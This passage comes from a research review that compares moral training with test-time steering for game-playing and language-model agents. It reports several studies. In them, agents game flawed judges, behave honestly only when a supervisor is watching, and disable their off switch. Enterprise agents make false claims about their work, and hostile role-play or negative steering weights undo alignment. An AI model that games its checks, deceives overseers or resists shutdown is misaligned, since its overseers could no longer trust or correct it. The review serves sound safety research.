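The deception classifier raises false alarms slightly more often than the killing classifier, but its precision is higher because deception is four times as common.

False alarms also add up when a designer uses several judges. If ten classifiers each wrongly flagged 7.5 per cent of harmless choices, and their errors were independent, a filter that removed any choice flagged by at least one of them would remove about 54 per cent of harmless choices. Real classifiers probably share many of their errors, so the loss would be smaller.

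### What a false alarm does

Suppose an agent can open a chest for 3 points or walk past it for no points. Both acts are harmless, but the judge mistakenly flags opening the chest as wrong. A filter or a large Q-value penalty practically stops the agent from opening it. Mixing the agent's policy equally with a confident judge's roughly halves how often the agent opens it.

At test time, the mistake affects one decision, although the judge will repeat it whenever the same scene comes up. Even one mistake can limit the agent's later progress if the chest contains a key it needs. But the stored value of opening the chest is still 3, so replacing the judge restores the old behaviour immediately.

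With reward shaping, a mistaken penalty also affects earlier decisions, just as a correct one does. The agent loses its reason to approach the chest, or even to enter the cellar that contains it, and may never find whatever else is there. Correcting this takes another training run.

Training does have one advantage, which is that a learning agent can find a way around a false alarm. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models to do sums with a judge that rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to add repeated English words, which fooled the program that detected the language. Both then learned the task.

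### Do false alarms only make agents cautious?

Mujtaba and colleagues accepted many false alarms because a missed harm may lead to a violation. They argue that false alarms pose less risk in MACHIAVELLI because the agents generally act more conservatively than standard baselines.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the harm. The killing classifier flags about eight harmless choices for every killing it catches. Most people would give up eight harmless moves to prevent a murder, at least outside a game. The unfairness classifier flags about 74 harmless choices for every unfair one it catches, which is much harder to justify.

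The steered agents lost a lot of points, but false alarms probably explain only a small part of the loss. With α at 1, the oracle, which makes no mistakes, earned only about one percentage point more than they did, so most of the loss came from choosing actions without regard to reward. False alarms may matter more at α = 0.5, but measuring that would require mixing the oracle with the base policy, and the researchers report no such test.

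The judge's errors had a clearer effect on ethics. With α at 1, the agent steered away from killing had a killing score about 1.7 times the oracle's. The ratio was 1.9 for deception and 4 for unfairness. Sampling may account for some of these differences, because a steered agent sometimes picks an action that its judge rates poorly.

A false alarm can also cause harm. Suppose the agent can either politely ask a guard to let it pass or lie to him, and the classifier that detects killing wrongly flags the polite request. It correctly doesn't flag the lie, so steering against killing makes the agent more likely to lie.

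The researchers suggest adjusting the classification threshold or weighting the two kinds of error differently in training. A higher threshold would help a filter or a harm penalty, but the researchers' mixture has no threshold. It only compares the choices in a scene with one another, so lowering every score by the same amount changes nothing. Weighting the errors differently would have little effect if it mainly shifted all the scores together.

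### What a missed harm does

Suppose an agent can "steal purse", "borrow purse" or leave the purse alone. The first two commands both take the purse permanently and earn 3 points, but the judge labels only "steal purse" as theft. The base policy has never tried "borrow purse", so it assigns that command a value of 0, the same as leaving the purse alone.

If the judge flags "steal purse" but not borrowing the purse, a test-time filter removes only the first option. The agent has no preference between the other two options, so it borrows the purse half the time. An agent trained with the same judge tries borrowing, earns 3 points and learns to do it 95 per cent of the time, while the judge no longer detects any theft.

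A larger penalty would not help if the model that predicts costs assigns no cost to an unsafe action. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) illustrates this with two actions, a safe one with a reward of 0 and an unsafe one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost model was never trained on the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The training algorithm measures the real violations and keeps raising the penalty weight. But the weight is multiplied by a predicted cost of 0, so the penalty stays at 0 and the agent stays unsafe while the weight grows without limit.

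An agent can also exploit a reward for good acts. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that has to rescue people who fall off a bridge. According to the thesis, rewarding the agent for each rescue would probably teach it to push people into the water so it could rescue them. In the experiments, the agent instead earned a reward only when the last person left the water. On its own, this rule would still let the agent earn the reward again by pushing someone in and pulling them out.

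### Experiments with agents that exploit a judge

The best recent evidence comes from language models that learn to solve problems while a judge marks their answers. A judge that accepts a wrong answer makes the same kind of mistake as a moral judge that misses a harm.

Egashira and colleagues started with a perfect judge of arithmetic and added errors on purpose. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and measured how many new sums each got right.

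| Errors added to the judge | Qwen, correct (%) | OLMo, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did limited damage because the models could not learn to trigger them, but the models did learn to use words that the judge wrongly rewarded. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it in front of mostly correct working, so they still learned something about sums. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text with made-up results. When the judge accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models did not learn to do this.

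Using a perfect judge at every tenth step largely fixed the milder failures, but preventing the collapse required using one at every second step.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used language models as judges, with flaws that nobody had planted. The model being trained exploited a flaw in 12 of the main runs. In only six of these, the first flaw it exploited was the one the judge accepted most often, but in all 12 it was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced answers with that flaw before training, and how often the judge accepted them. A 97.9 per cent accurate judge was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while a 93.3 per cent accurate judge was exploited in one of three.

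These models rarely produced the flawed answers naturally, so the researchers first fine-tuned them to do so more often. A game-playing agent may not need this step, because harmful acts often earn points and it will already be trying them. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare. By analogy, the risk may be greatest in games where honest play rarely earns points.

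Not every flaw in a judge leads to exploitation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that an error's frequency matters less than whether the model can find and repeat it. One of its examples is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), in which faulty tests accepted some incorrect programs. This inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The study found no sign that the models learned to produce more of the incorrect programs that passed.

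A fixed policy cannot learn a judge's flaws, but a test-time method that searches through many actions might still pick one the judge has wrongly approved. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from simulated robots and vehicles that propose 16 actions at each step, discard those a learned critic rates unsafe, and take the most rewarding of the rest. In the three tasks where violations occurred, the critic had rated the action safe at 12.5 to 25.7 per cent of the steps preceding a violation. Across all five tasks in that test, it flagged 9 to 32 per cent of the safe steps as unsafe. In a separate test, raising the number of proposals from 1 to 64 reduced violations in two tasks and left them at zero in three, so there was no sign that searching more exploited the critic's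 errors. The agents had also trained with this critic, so the result does not isolate the effect of filtering.

### When the setting changes

The error rates that Mujtaba and colleagues published already reflect some change of setting, because the test games were new to the classifiers. But all the games come from the same benchmark and use the same definitions of harm.

The judge that Hendrycks and colleagues used in 2021 faced a larger change, from everyday scenarios to text-adventure commands. It was right on only 63.4 per cent of a hard set of everyday questions. In the games, it scored an immoral command higher than a randomly chosen other command 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

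An agent's learning can also change the behaviour that the judge has to assess. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. They conclude that a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy during training. A fixed policy largely avoids this problem, but steering can still take the agent into scenes it rarely visited before, and a critic trained on the agent's recordings will have had few examples of those scenes to learn from.

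An agent trained with reward shaping can run without a judge, but its learned values may also be wrong in a new setting, where no judge would catch its mistakes.

### When people disagree about what is right

Counting a judge's errors requires a correct answer, and people often disagree about ethics. Mujtaba and colleagues left out examples on which crowdworkers did not reach a consensus, so their classifiers learned only from agreed cases. The classifiers still score contested cases, but those scores may not reflect how divided people are. If six in ten annotators would call a white lie deception, a classifier trained on all the votes might estimate 60 per cent. One trained only on clear cases could give 5 or 95 per cent, depending on which of those cases the wording resembles. The agent would then permit or avoid the lie as firmly as if everyone agreed.

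Hendrycks and colleagues handled disagreement between moral traditions by labelling an event if at least one of five traditions (law, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, ordinary morality or utilitarianism) considered it morally significant. Their labels can therefore count an act as immoral even if some of these traditions would permit it. The high agreement between their annotators shows that the annotators applied the scheme consistently, but it doesn't show that other people would accept the scheme.

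People can also accept the same rule and apply it differently. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, the agent had a duty not to push people off the bridge. The training reward penalised it only for pushing someone, but the moral judge expected it to stay off the bridge whenever another person was there. The judge could therefore correct an agent that had followed the rule as its reward defined it. Repeating the correction would not have taught the agent to stay off the bridge, because the feedback changed only its duties and their priority order, not the reward that had taught it how to carry them out.

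## Do the same trade-offs hold for language-model agents?

The same trade-offs hold in part for language-model agents. A company that wants a language model to behave ethically can also train it or steer it at test time. But because one language model does many jobs, the company may not have to repeat the moral training for every environment. However, moral training can damage the model's other abilities.

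### How a language model acts as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so it is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. In an agent, other software turns the text into actions such as sending an email. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses the simplest arrangement, in which the prompt describes a game and the model replies with the name of a move.

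Reinforcement learning works much the same way for language models as for other agents. The model writes a reply, a judge or a game scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. The usual algorithm is PPO, with a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour and losing the ability to write coherently. The reweighting formula comes from the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty, so training and steering can in principle have the same target policy.

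Language-model agents have far more possible actions than game agents. A judge can score every choice in a MACHIAVELLI scene, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token replies, so the judge can score only a small sample of them. The agents' starting policies also differ. A game agent's base policy has learned only to collect points, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about right and wrong, and its developer has usually already trained it to behave well.

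Retraining a large language model also takes far more computation than the few hours of training a MACHIAVELLI agent needs. Designers reduce the computation with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They may also need only one training run for each set of values, instead of one for every environment, but only if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

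### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant and colleagues tested this with Gemma2-2b-it, a model with about two billion parameters. It played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns one point more in the current round, whatever the other player does.

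The opponent played tit-for-tat, which means copying the model's previous move. The researchers compared four rewards:

| Reward | What the model receives | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | To defect |
| Duty-based | −3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | To keep the rule almost always, and mostly to cooperate |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
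| Selfish plus duty | Its own points, minus 3 for breaking the rule | To keep the rule, while cooperating about half the time |

The penalty of 3 was large enough because breaking the rule gains only 1 point. The selfish result is more surprising, because a selfish player with any foresight would cooperate against tit-for-tat. Always cooperating earns 3 points a round, while always defecting earns 1 a round after the first. The model's defection suggests that the training credited each move only with its immediate reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about foresight.

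All of this ran on a single graphics card, and LoRA trained about 5 per cent as many parameters as the model has. The researchers also spent 500 episodes training a model to be selfish, then another 500 training it with a moral reward. In later tests, it played much like models that had received only moral rewards.

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the lessons carried over to four other games, with new names for the moves. The duty-based model still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model cooperated everywhere, even in a game where the players earn more in total by defecting, so it had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to raise the total. When the researchers kept the old names but swapped their meanings, the models could not adjust.

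### Rewarding the reasoning

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) tried to teach a model the reasoning behind moral decisions, rather than which moves to make in one game. They used dilemmas such as whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately for utilitarian, duty-based and virtue ethics. The model gained 3 points for choosing the action that the target theory favours and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned up to 2 points for using the theory's typical vocabulary. A wrong choice could therefore earn at most 1 point, less than the 3 points a right choice earned without any vocabulary bonus.

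On 50 unseen dilemmas, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the duty-based score from 0.207 to 0.657. Virtue ethics started at 0.586 and never improved. The scores come from a softmax, which magnifies differences, so 0.964 does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96 per cent of the time. An and Du also reported the best score reached at any point in training, and they used the same 50 dilemmas to find it. The duty-based score peaked at step 75 of 150 and then fell.

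Training doesn't always need a reward for each choice. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated the best moves for a selfish player and for a moral one, then trained GPT-4o to imitate them. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers using a written list of principles and then learns from the improved versions, so changing the list requires another training run.

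### Three ways to steer a language model in use

The most familiar method is an ethical prompt, which gives the model written instructions on how to behave. A prompt is easy to change and works even when the developer keeps the model's parameters secret, but the model may not follow it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models on a prisoner's dilemma set in a moral context, such as a choice about green production. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o still cooperated fairly often, but DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B rarely did, whatever their opponent did.

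A second method has the model propose several outputs, which a judge scores before the agent uses one. Like reweighting, this method depends on the base policy sometimes doing the right thing. If a model writes a harmful reply 30 per cent of the time, four independent attempts will all be harmful only 0.8 per cent of the time, so a perfect judge would nearly always find a harmless one. But if the model writes harmful replies 95 per cent of the time, all four will be harmful in 81 per cent of cases. Producing four replies instead of one also means generating four times as much text.

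Overman and Bayati used this method on MACHIAVELLI. In one test, on the game *Pendragon Rising*, violations fell from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent and the agent kept 76 per cent of its reward. The researchers defined the agent's safe default as the action with the fewest violations under the benchmark's own scheme, which gave the method an unusually good fallback and made the test closer to one with an oracle.

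The third method, *activation steering*, changes the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A designer can average these numbers over two sets of examples, such as honest and dishonest replies, and subtract one average from the other. The designer then adds the difference to the activations while the model writes. This requires access to the model's internals, and adding too much makes the model write nonsense.

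Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, list three costs of such methods. They slow the model down, some of them damage its general abilities, and they can fail in unfamiliar situations because they don't learn from large sets of examples. The researchers also ran a small comparison on Llama-2-7b-chat, choosing one recent method of each kind:

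| Method | Adversarial attacks resisted (%) | Harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 37.6 | 5.1 |
| Fine-tuning (SafeDecoding) | 94.6 | 54.4 |
| Prompt with examples (URIAL) | 66.6 | 15.9 |
| Activation steering (SCANS) | 97.8 | 0.8 |
| Check after writing (RA-LLM) | 98.0 | 36.1 |

The fine-tuned model refused more than half of the harmless questions, and each such refusal is a false alarm. Activation steering did best overall. But the table covers only one method of each kind and a model from 2023, so it can't show whether training-time or test-time methods are better. The test-time methods differ from one another about as much as they differ from fine-tuning.

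### Does moral training survive hostile role-play?

An agent reads emails, web pages and the output of other programs, any of which may contain instructions from an attacker. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) tested whether the effects of moral training persist when the model is told to play an unethical role. The study used Gemma-2-27b, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B.

Singh trained the models on the prisoner's dilemma and added one of two moral rewards to the game's points. The first scored the model's moves, as Tennant and colleagues had done. This reward was *sparse*, because Gemma-2-27b already cooperated in over 95 per cent of rounds and the moral term applied to only 10 of 3,040 replies. The second was *dense*, because another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the moral reasoning in every reply from 0 to 4. As a control, Singh trained further models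 with random scores from 0 to 4.

The main test used 205 short stories on subjects such as corruption and whistleblowing. Each story offered four choices, rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, so a lower average is better. Singh tested Gemma-2-27b on every story without an attack and under five kinds of hostile role-play, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Training for the models in the middle three rows of this table also included hostile roles in a quarter of episodes. The last row shows the untrained model with a direction added to its activations.

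| Gemma-2-27b | Score without attack | Average rise under attack | Score when playing a named character | Moral questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.280 | 78.0 |
| Random reward | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.282 | 78.1 |
| Sparse moral reward | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.197 | 67.2 |
| Dense moral reward | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.167 | 67.9 |
| Untrained, direction added | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.198 | 74.5 |

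Both moral rewards made the model much harder to corrupt, and the dense one worked slightly better. The model with random rewards had the same practice with hostile roles but barely improved, so the practice doesn't explain the gain. In a smaller test with 30 stories, models trained without hostile roles resisted corruption about as well.

It is surprising that ten rewards out of 3,040 could have such a large effect. Singh suggests that rare but consistent rewards may push the model in a useful direction. But the random control gave a reward on every reply, so it can't rule out that some other sparse reward would have worked too. Similarly, some of the dense reward's benefit may come from imitating the reasoning style of its judge, which was a more capable model.

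Moral training made the models behave better under pressure, but it also lowered their accuracy on yes-or-no questions about right and wrong by about 11 percentage points. A game score would not show this decline.

The evidence from the smaller models is weaker. Gemma-2-9b learned to resist four kinds of attack but not the fifth, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B were too uncertain to support a conclusion. Singh also tried placing an ethical prompt before the attack, stating that the model's principles could not be overridden. Against named-character role-play, this prompt reduced the unethical scores by at most 14 per cent on the largest model. On the two smaller models, it raised them in six of eight cases.

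### One direction reproduced most of the training

Singh then asked whether steering could give an untrained model the same resistance. The first step was to run the untrained model and the dense-reward model on the same attacked prompts and record their activations at layer 21. The direction d is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. As the untrained model read and wrote, Singh added a multiple of it to the activations h at every token:

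h′ = h + k d

With k at 2,000, the direction reduced the average rise under attack from 0.173 to 0.054. Training had reduced it to 0.030, so the direction achieved 83 per cent of training's reduction (0.119 out of 0.143). It lowered performance on the moral questions by only 3.5 percentage points.

The rise under attack depended heavily on k. At k = 1,000, it was still 0.107. At 4,000, it fell to 0.016, lower than with training, but the model behaved less ethically when nobody was attacking it. At 8,000, the rise was close to zero, but most of the model's replies in the test were unreadable and its answers to the moral questions were no better than guesses. This measure is therefore misleading unless the model still works.

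Training and steering were both weaker against role-play as a named fictional character. Training had made the model almost immune to role-play as an invented character of the same type, but a famous one still drew it into unethical choices. Singh writes that the steering direction recovered only 29 per cent in this case. That figure is the drop from the untrained model's score, from 0.280 to 0.198, and full training lowered the score by only 40 per cent. After subtracting each model's score without an attack, the direction recovered about 83 per cent of training's benefit here too.

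Training is still necessary, because Singh needed a trained model to calculate the direction. Singh also calculated it from the same 1,025 attacked prompts that the test used, and chose the layer and the multiple after looking at results from those stories, so it could perform worse on new ones. Still, the experiment suggests that most of this moral training amounts to a simple shift in the model's activations, which a user can switch on and off.

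### Editing the model's parameters

*Model editing* falls between training and steering. It permanently changes the parameters, as training does, but uses one or a few examples instead of a long training run. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited either what a model does in one scenario or how it judges one action. Their benchmark has 1,001 moral scenarios, some of them from Jiminy Cricket.

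Researchers compared three main methods. ROME finds the parameters that matter for a particular response and changes them directly, while FT-M fine-tunes part of the model. In-context editing describes the desired behaviour in the prompt without changing any parameters. The two methods that change parameters generally worked better than prompting, but they require access to the model's parameters. When prompted, newer commercial models followed instructions to behave ethically more readily than instructions to behave unethically.

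A single edit also changed how the model behaved in other moral scenarios, for better or worse depending on the edit. This is a side effect, because an ideal edit would change only the behavior it targets, but it is welcome when the edit is benevolent. The model's other abilities barely changed. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average scores of an edited Llama3-8b stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the original's. Huang and colleagues point out that such small changes make a malicious edit hard to notice.

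### Comparisons on more methods and newer models

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of steering methods, though it is not about ethics. It tested how well 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, made two Gemma-2 models express a chosen concept, and how much they damaged fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. Any activation-steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also caused more damage overall. Stronger steering generally did more harm to other abilities, much as a higher α lowers a game-playing agent's score.

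Newer models still misbehave in ordinary work. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 current models as agents using simulated business software. In 918 of 2,304 answered runs (40 per cent), the models committed violations such as making false claims about what they had done or sending sensitive data to the wrong people. The four best models did so in 22 to 24 per cent of their runs, and the worst in 55 per cent. The benchmark shows how much misbehaviour remains, but it did not compare training with steering.

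Well-known tests can miss these problems. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested a prompt for ethical reasoning on two published scenarios in which an agent has a reason to blackmail an executive or leak company secrets. The four models tested refused to do either even without the prompt, so the experiment could not measure whether the prompt helped.

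## Can test-time steering add to, or undo, what training taught?

Test-time steering can add to or undo what training taught, but strong steering mostly replaces the trained policy. Mujtaba and colleagues applied their mixture to RL-AC, the agent trained with an artificial conscience, steering it away from violations in some runs and towards them in others. In both directions, RL-AC behaved much like an agent trained for reward alone.

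### Steering an agent that already has a conscience

| Steering strength | Points, base agent | Points, RL-AC | Violation score, base agent | Violation score, RL-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.67 | 27.65 | 162.05 | 105.70 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 106.0 | 104.0 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 101.8 | 103.0 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 96.4 | 96.4 |

Steering RL-AC with α at 0.8 cut its points by more than half but its total violations by only 9 per cent. It had a much larger effect on whichever act the judge targeted. Intending harm fell from 114 to 62, killing from 102 to 74 and deception from 98 to 73. But the base agent, when steered equally strongly, scored within two points of RL-AC on each of these acts, so the earlier training added almost nothing.

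The formula for the mixture explains why. If two agents share a judge, the difference between their steered policies is:

π₁(a) − π₂(a) = (1 − α) [ P₁(a) − P₂(a) ]

If training with a conscience lowers the probability of a killing from 90 to 10 per cent, setting α to 0.8 shrinks that difference from 80 percentage points to 16.

This doesn't explain the results at α = 0.2, where 64 of the 80 percentage points should remain but the gap in total violations fell from 56 points to 2. The unsteered agents may have chosen their actions by a more decisive rule than the steered ones, which would also explain why both agents lost about a third of their points at the weakest setting. Another possible reason is that the mixture used RL-AC's Q-values without the harm penalty. If the penalty affected only RL-AC's choice of actions, leaving it out would remove most of the conscience.

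Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that steering reduced violations less in RL-AC than in the base agent because training had already changed RL-AC's action probabilities. That is true of the totals, but it doesn't explain why the two agents became so similar.

### Steering against the conscience

For the reverse test, the researchers flipped the judge's sign, as they had for the base agent. These are the results with α at 0.8:

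| Measure | RL-AC, unsteered | RL-AC, steered towards the act | Base agent, unsteered | Base agent, steered towards the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 98.4 | 162.1 | 141.8 | 158.8 |
| Killing | 102.3 | 163.0 | 162.2 | 144.4 |
| Stealing | 104.9 | 137.3 | 134.4 | 136.6 |
| Intending harm | 113.8 | 164.4 | 171.5 | 156.5 |
| Trespassing | 102.3 | 116.2 | 197.3 | 120.5 |
| Unfairness | 120.6 | 108.2 | 171.7 | 101.6 |
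| All violations | 105.7 | 110.6 | 162.1 | 109.8 |
| Points (%) | 27.65 | 14.6 | 29.67 | 14.4 |

RL-AC's deception rose well above the unaligned agent's level, and its killing and stealing rose slightly above it. The other seven acts stayed below that level, and unfairness, whose classifier was poor, fell. RL-AC's conscience gave it no visible protection, since it killed more often than the base agent under the same steering and scored within ten points of it on every other act.

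Total violations barely changed because steering targeted only one kind of act in each agent. The judge for deception, for example, doesn't score trespassing, so an agent that mostly follows it trespasses about as often as a random player. Steering also didn't restore the unaligned agent's skill. The reversed agents earned about half as many points, only slightly more than random play, so steering reversed training's effect on particular acts but not on the agent as a whole.

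Weaker steering kept more of the points but reversed less of the training's effect. With α at 0.2, RL-AC earned 18.7 per cent of the points, its deception rose to 116, and its killing didn't rise.

Averaging makes this kind of reversal easy because neither policy can rule out an action that the other favours. Suppose the only options are killing and not killing, and RL-AC would kill once in 1,000 times while a reversed judge would kill 99 times in 100. A mixture with α at 0.5 kills about half the time. Multiplying the two policies' probabilities and rescaling them lowers this to 9 per cent, which preserves more of the trained restraint. A user could still overcome that restraint by giving the judge more weight, unless the trained policy gives killing a probability of exactly zero.

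### What does an agent learn while something overrides it?

A user can also undo an agent's good behaviour by removing a filter that was on during training. The agent's behaviour then depends on its learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, which studies agents whose chosen action may differ from the one carried out, for example because a supervisor steps in.

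Suppose a supervisor stops the agent from killing the lizard nine times in ten and releases the lizard instead. The agent sees which action was carried out, so it still learns that killing earns 3 points. It also has to work out what picking up the lizard is worth:

- Q-learning uses the best action in the next scene, whether or not the supervisor would allow it. Picking up the lizard is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, as if there were no supervisor.
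- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that is actually carried out next. If the agent always tries to kill, picking up the lizard is worth only 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.27.

A variant called *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action from the agent's own policy and, like Q-learning, ends up ignoring the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt proved that both algorithms learn the best policy for a world without overrides if they keep trying every action in every state. Neither learns to avoid killing the lizard, so both will kill it once the supervisor is gone.

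Algorithms that keep whichever policy earns the most reward, such as evolution strategies, fully account for the supervisor, which can be worse. In one experiment, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, and could either complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Exploiting the flaw earned 1 point in the simulation and 3 in reality, while honest work earned 0 and 2. Before any real task, a supervisor tested the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

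| Algorithm | What the agent learned to do | Disabled its off switch in another test? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Choose the real task, cheat and get caught | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Choose the real task, cheat and get caught | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Cheat in the simulation, where nobody intervened | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality | Yes |

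All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result in the oversight test. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low reward, because their cheating shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed. But ignoring overrides isn't always good. In a third test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking it made many of the agent's later actions random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky.

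These results fit the suspicion about RL-AC, which uses a form of Q-learning. If its conscience changed only which actions it tried, it should eventually learn the same Q-values as the base agent. However, the theorem applies to Q-values stored in a table and learned with unlimited exploration, while RL-AC used a neural network and 50,000 steps.

### Keeping the same filter on

If the agent records the action it proposed instead of the one carried out, the filter becomes part of its environment, and even Q-learning takes it into account. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a perfect filter blocks only actions that would make a later failure unavoidable, an agent that learns the best policy under the filter earns as much as the best safe policy and never fails during training.

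The guarantee holds only while the same filter stays on. If the filter always turns "kill lizard" into "release lizard", the agent earns 0 for proposing either one. It therefore has no reason to prefer the safe proposal and may propose killing the lizard half the time. Without the filter, it would carry out those proposals and kill the lizard.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, warn that agents can come to depend on a filter in this way. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the filter corrects it, with larger penalties for larger corrections. For the lizard, a penalty of 5 per correction would make a softmax agent propose killing less than once in 100 scenes. The agent then learns from the filter's decisions, but the researchers note no guarantee that every action it proposes will be safe.

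Training with the filter on also helps when the filter stays on in deployment. In the drone experiments, a controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter began correcting it, much as Pac-Man kept heading for cells that its filter had forbidden. A controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment for robots that compete with each other, so that they learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

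### Training an agent to accept a preference

A designer who expects users to want different values can train a *preference-conditioned policy*, which takes a list of weights as an extra input, such as 0.8 for avoiding harm and 0.2 for earning points. The weights vary during training, and the agent learns to maximise the weighted sum of its separate rewards. A user can later change the weights without retraining the agent or running a judge.

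In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) found that agents in three games didn't always respond correctly to the weights. They gave trained agents 30 sets of weights and measured the rank correlation between each weight and the reward it was supposed to increase. A correlation of 1 means a higher weight always brought more of that reward.

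The agent worked well in Tetris, where the correlations between the weights and their matching rewards were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70 for the three objectives. When the researchers changed the weights halfway through a game to favour rotating pieces, the agent soon began rotating them more. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for one objective but −0.66 for another, so raising the second weight tended to lower its matching reward. In a battle game, the weight on towers had almost no effect, with a correlation of 0.06. An agent with a weight for honesty could fail in the same ways, so a designer would need to test each weight separately.

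Ordinary performance measures can fail to show that an agent ignores the user's chosen weights. One common measure is calculated as if the user always gets the best outcome the agent has produced for those weights. In Snake, an agent that ignored the weights scored 1.99 on this measure, compared with 1.97 for the one that used them. The agent that ignored them also often played better, so training an agent to respond to the weights can make it somewhat less skilled.

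Language models can take the objectives' weights as text. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 11 combinations of weights, ranging from all the weight on one objective to all of it on the other. When the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, the order of the model's results matched the order of the weights perfectly. It also scored 10.22 on hypervolume, which measures how large a range of outcomes a set of solutions matches or beats, while the rival methods scored between 8.9 and 9.3. Reward models scored the answers, so it is less clear how well people would think the model followed their preferences.

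Choosing the training weights at random can leave a model poor at harder combinations of preferences. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) therefore keeps shifting the training towards the weights the model currently handles worst. The user writes an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the question. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as long as the fastest rival method and about a tenth as long as training a separate model for each preference.

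### Blending an aligned model with an unaligned one

Another design keeps both versions of a language model and blends their outputs. If h_aligned and h_ref are the logits that the aligned model and the original model give to the possible next tokens, the blended policy is:

π = softmax( λ h_aligned + (1 − λ) h_ref )

Suppose there are two possible replies, and the harmful one has a probability of 50 per cent under the original model and 10 per cent under the aligned model. Setting λ to 0.5 gives the harmful reply a probability of 25 per cent. Setting λ to 2 lowers it to about 1 per cent, less than under either model. Setting λ to −1 raises it to 90 per cent, so the same control can reverse the alignment.

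Blending works like reweighting, with λ setting the strength. If the aligned model was trained with a KL penalty of β, the blend approximates a model trained with a penalty of β/λ, so a user can try different penalties without retraining.

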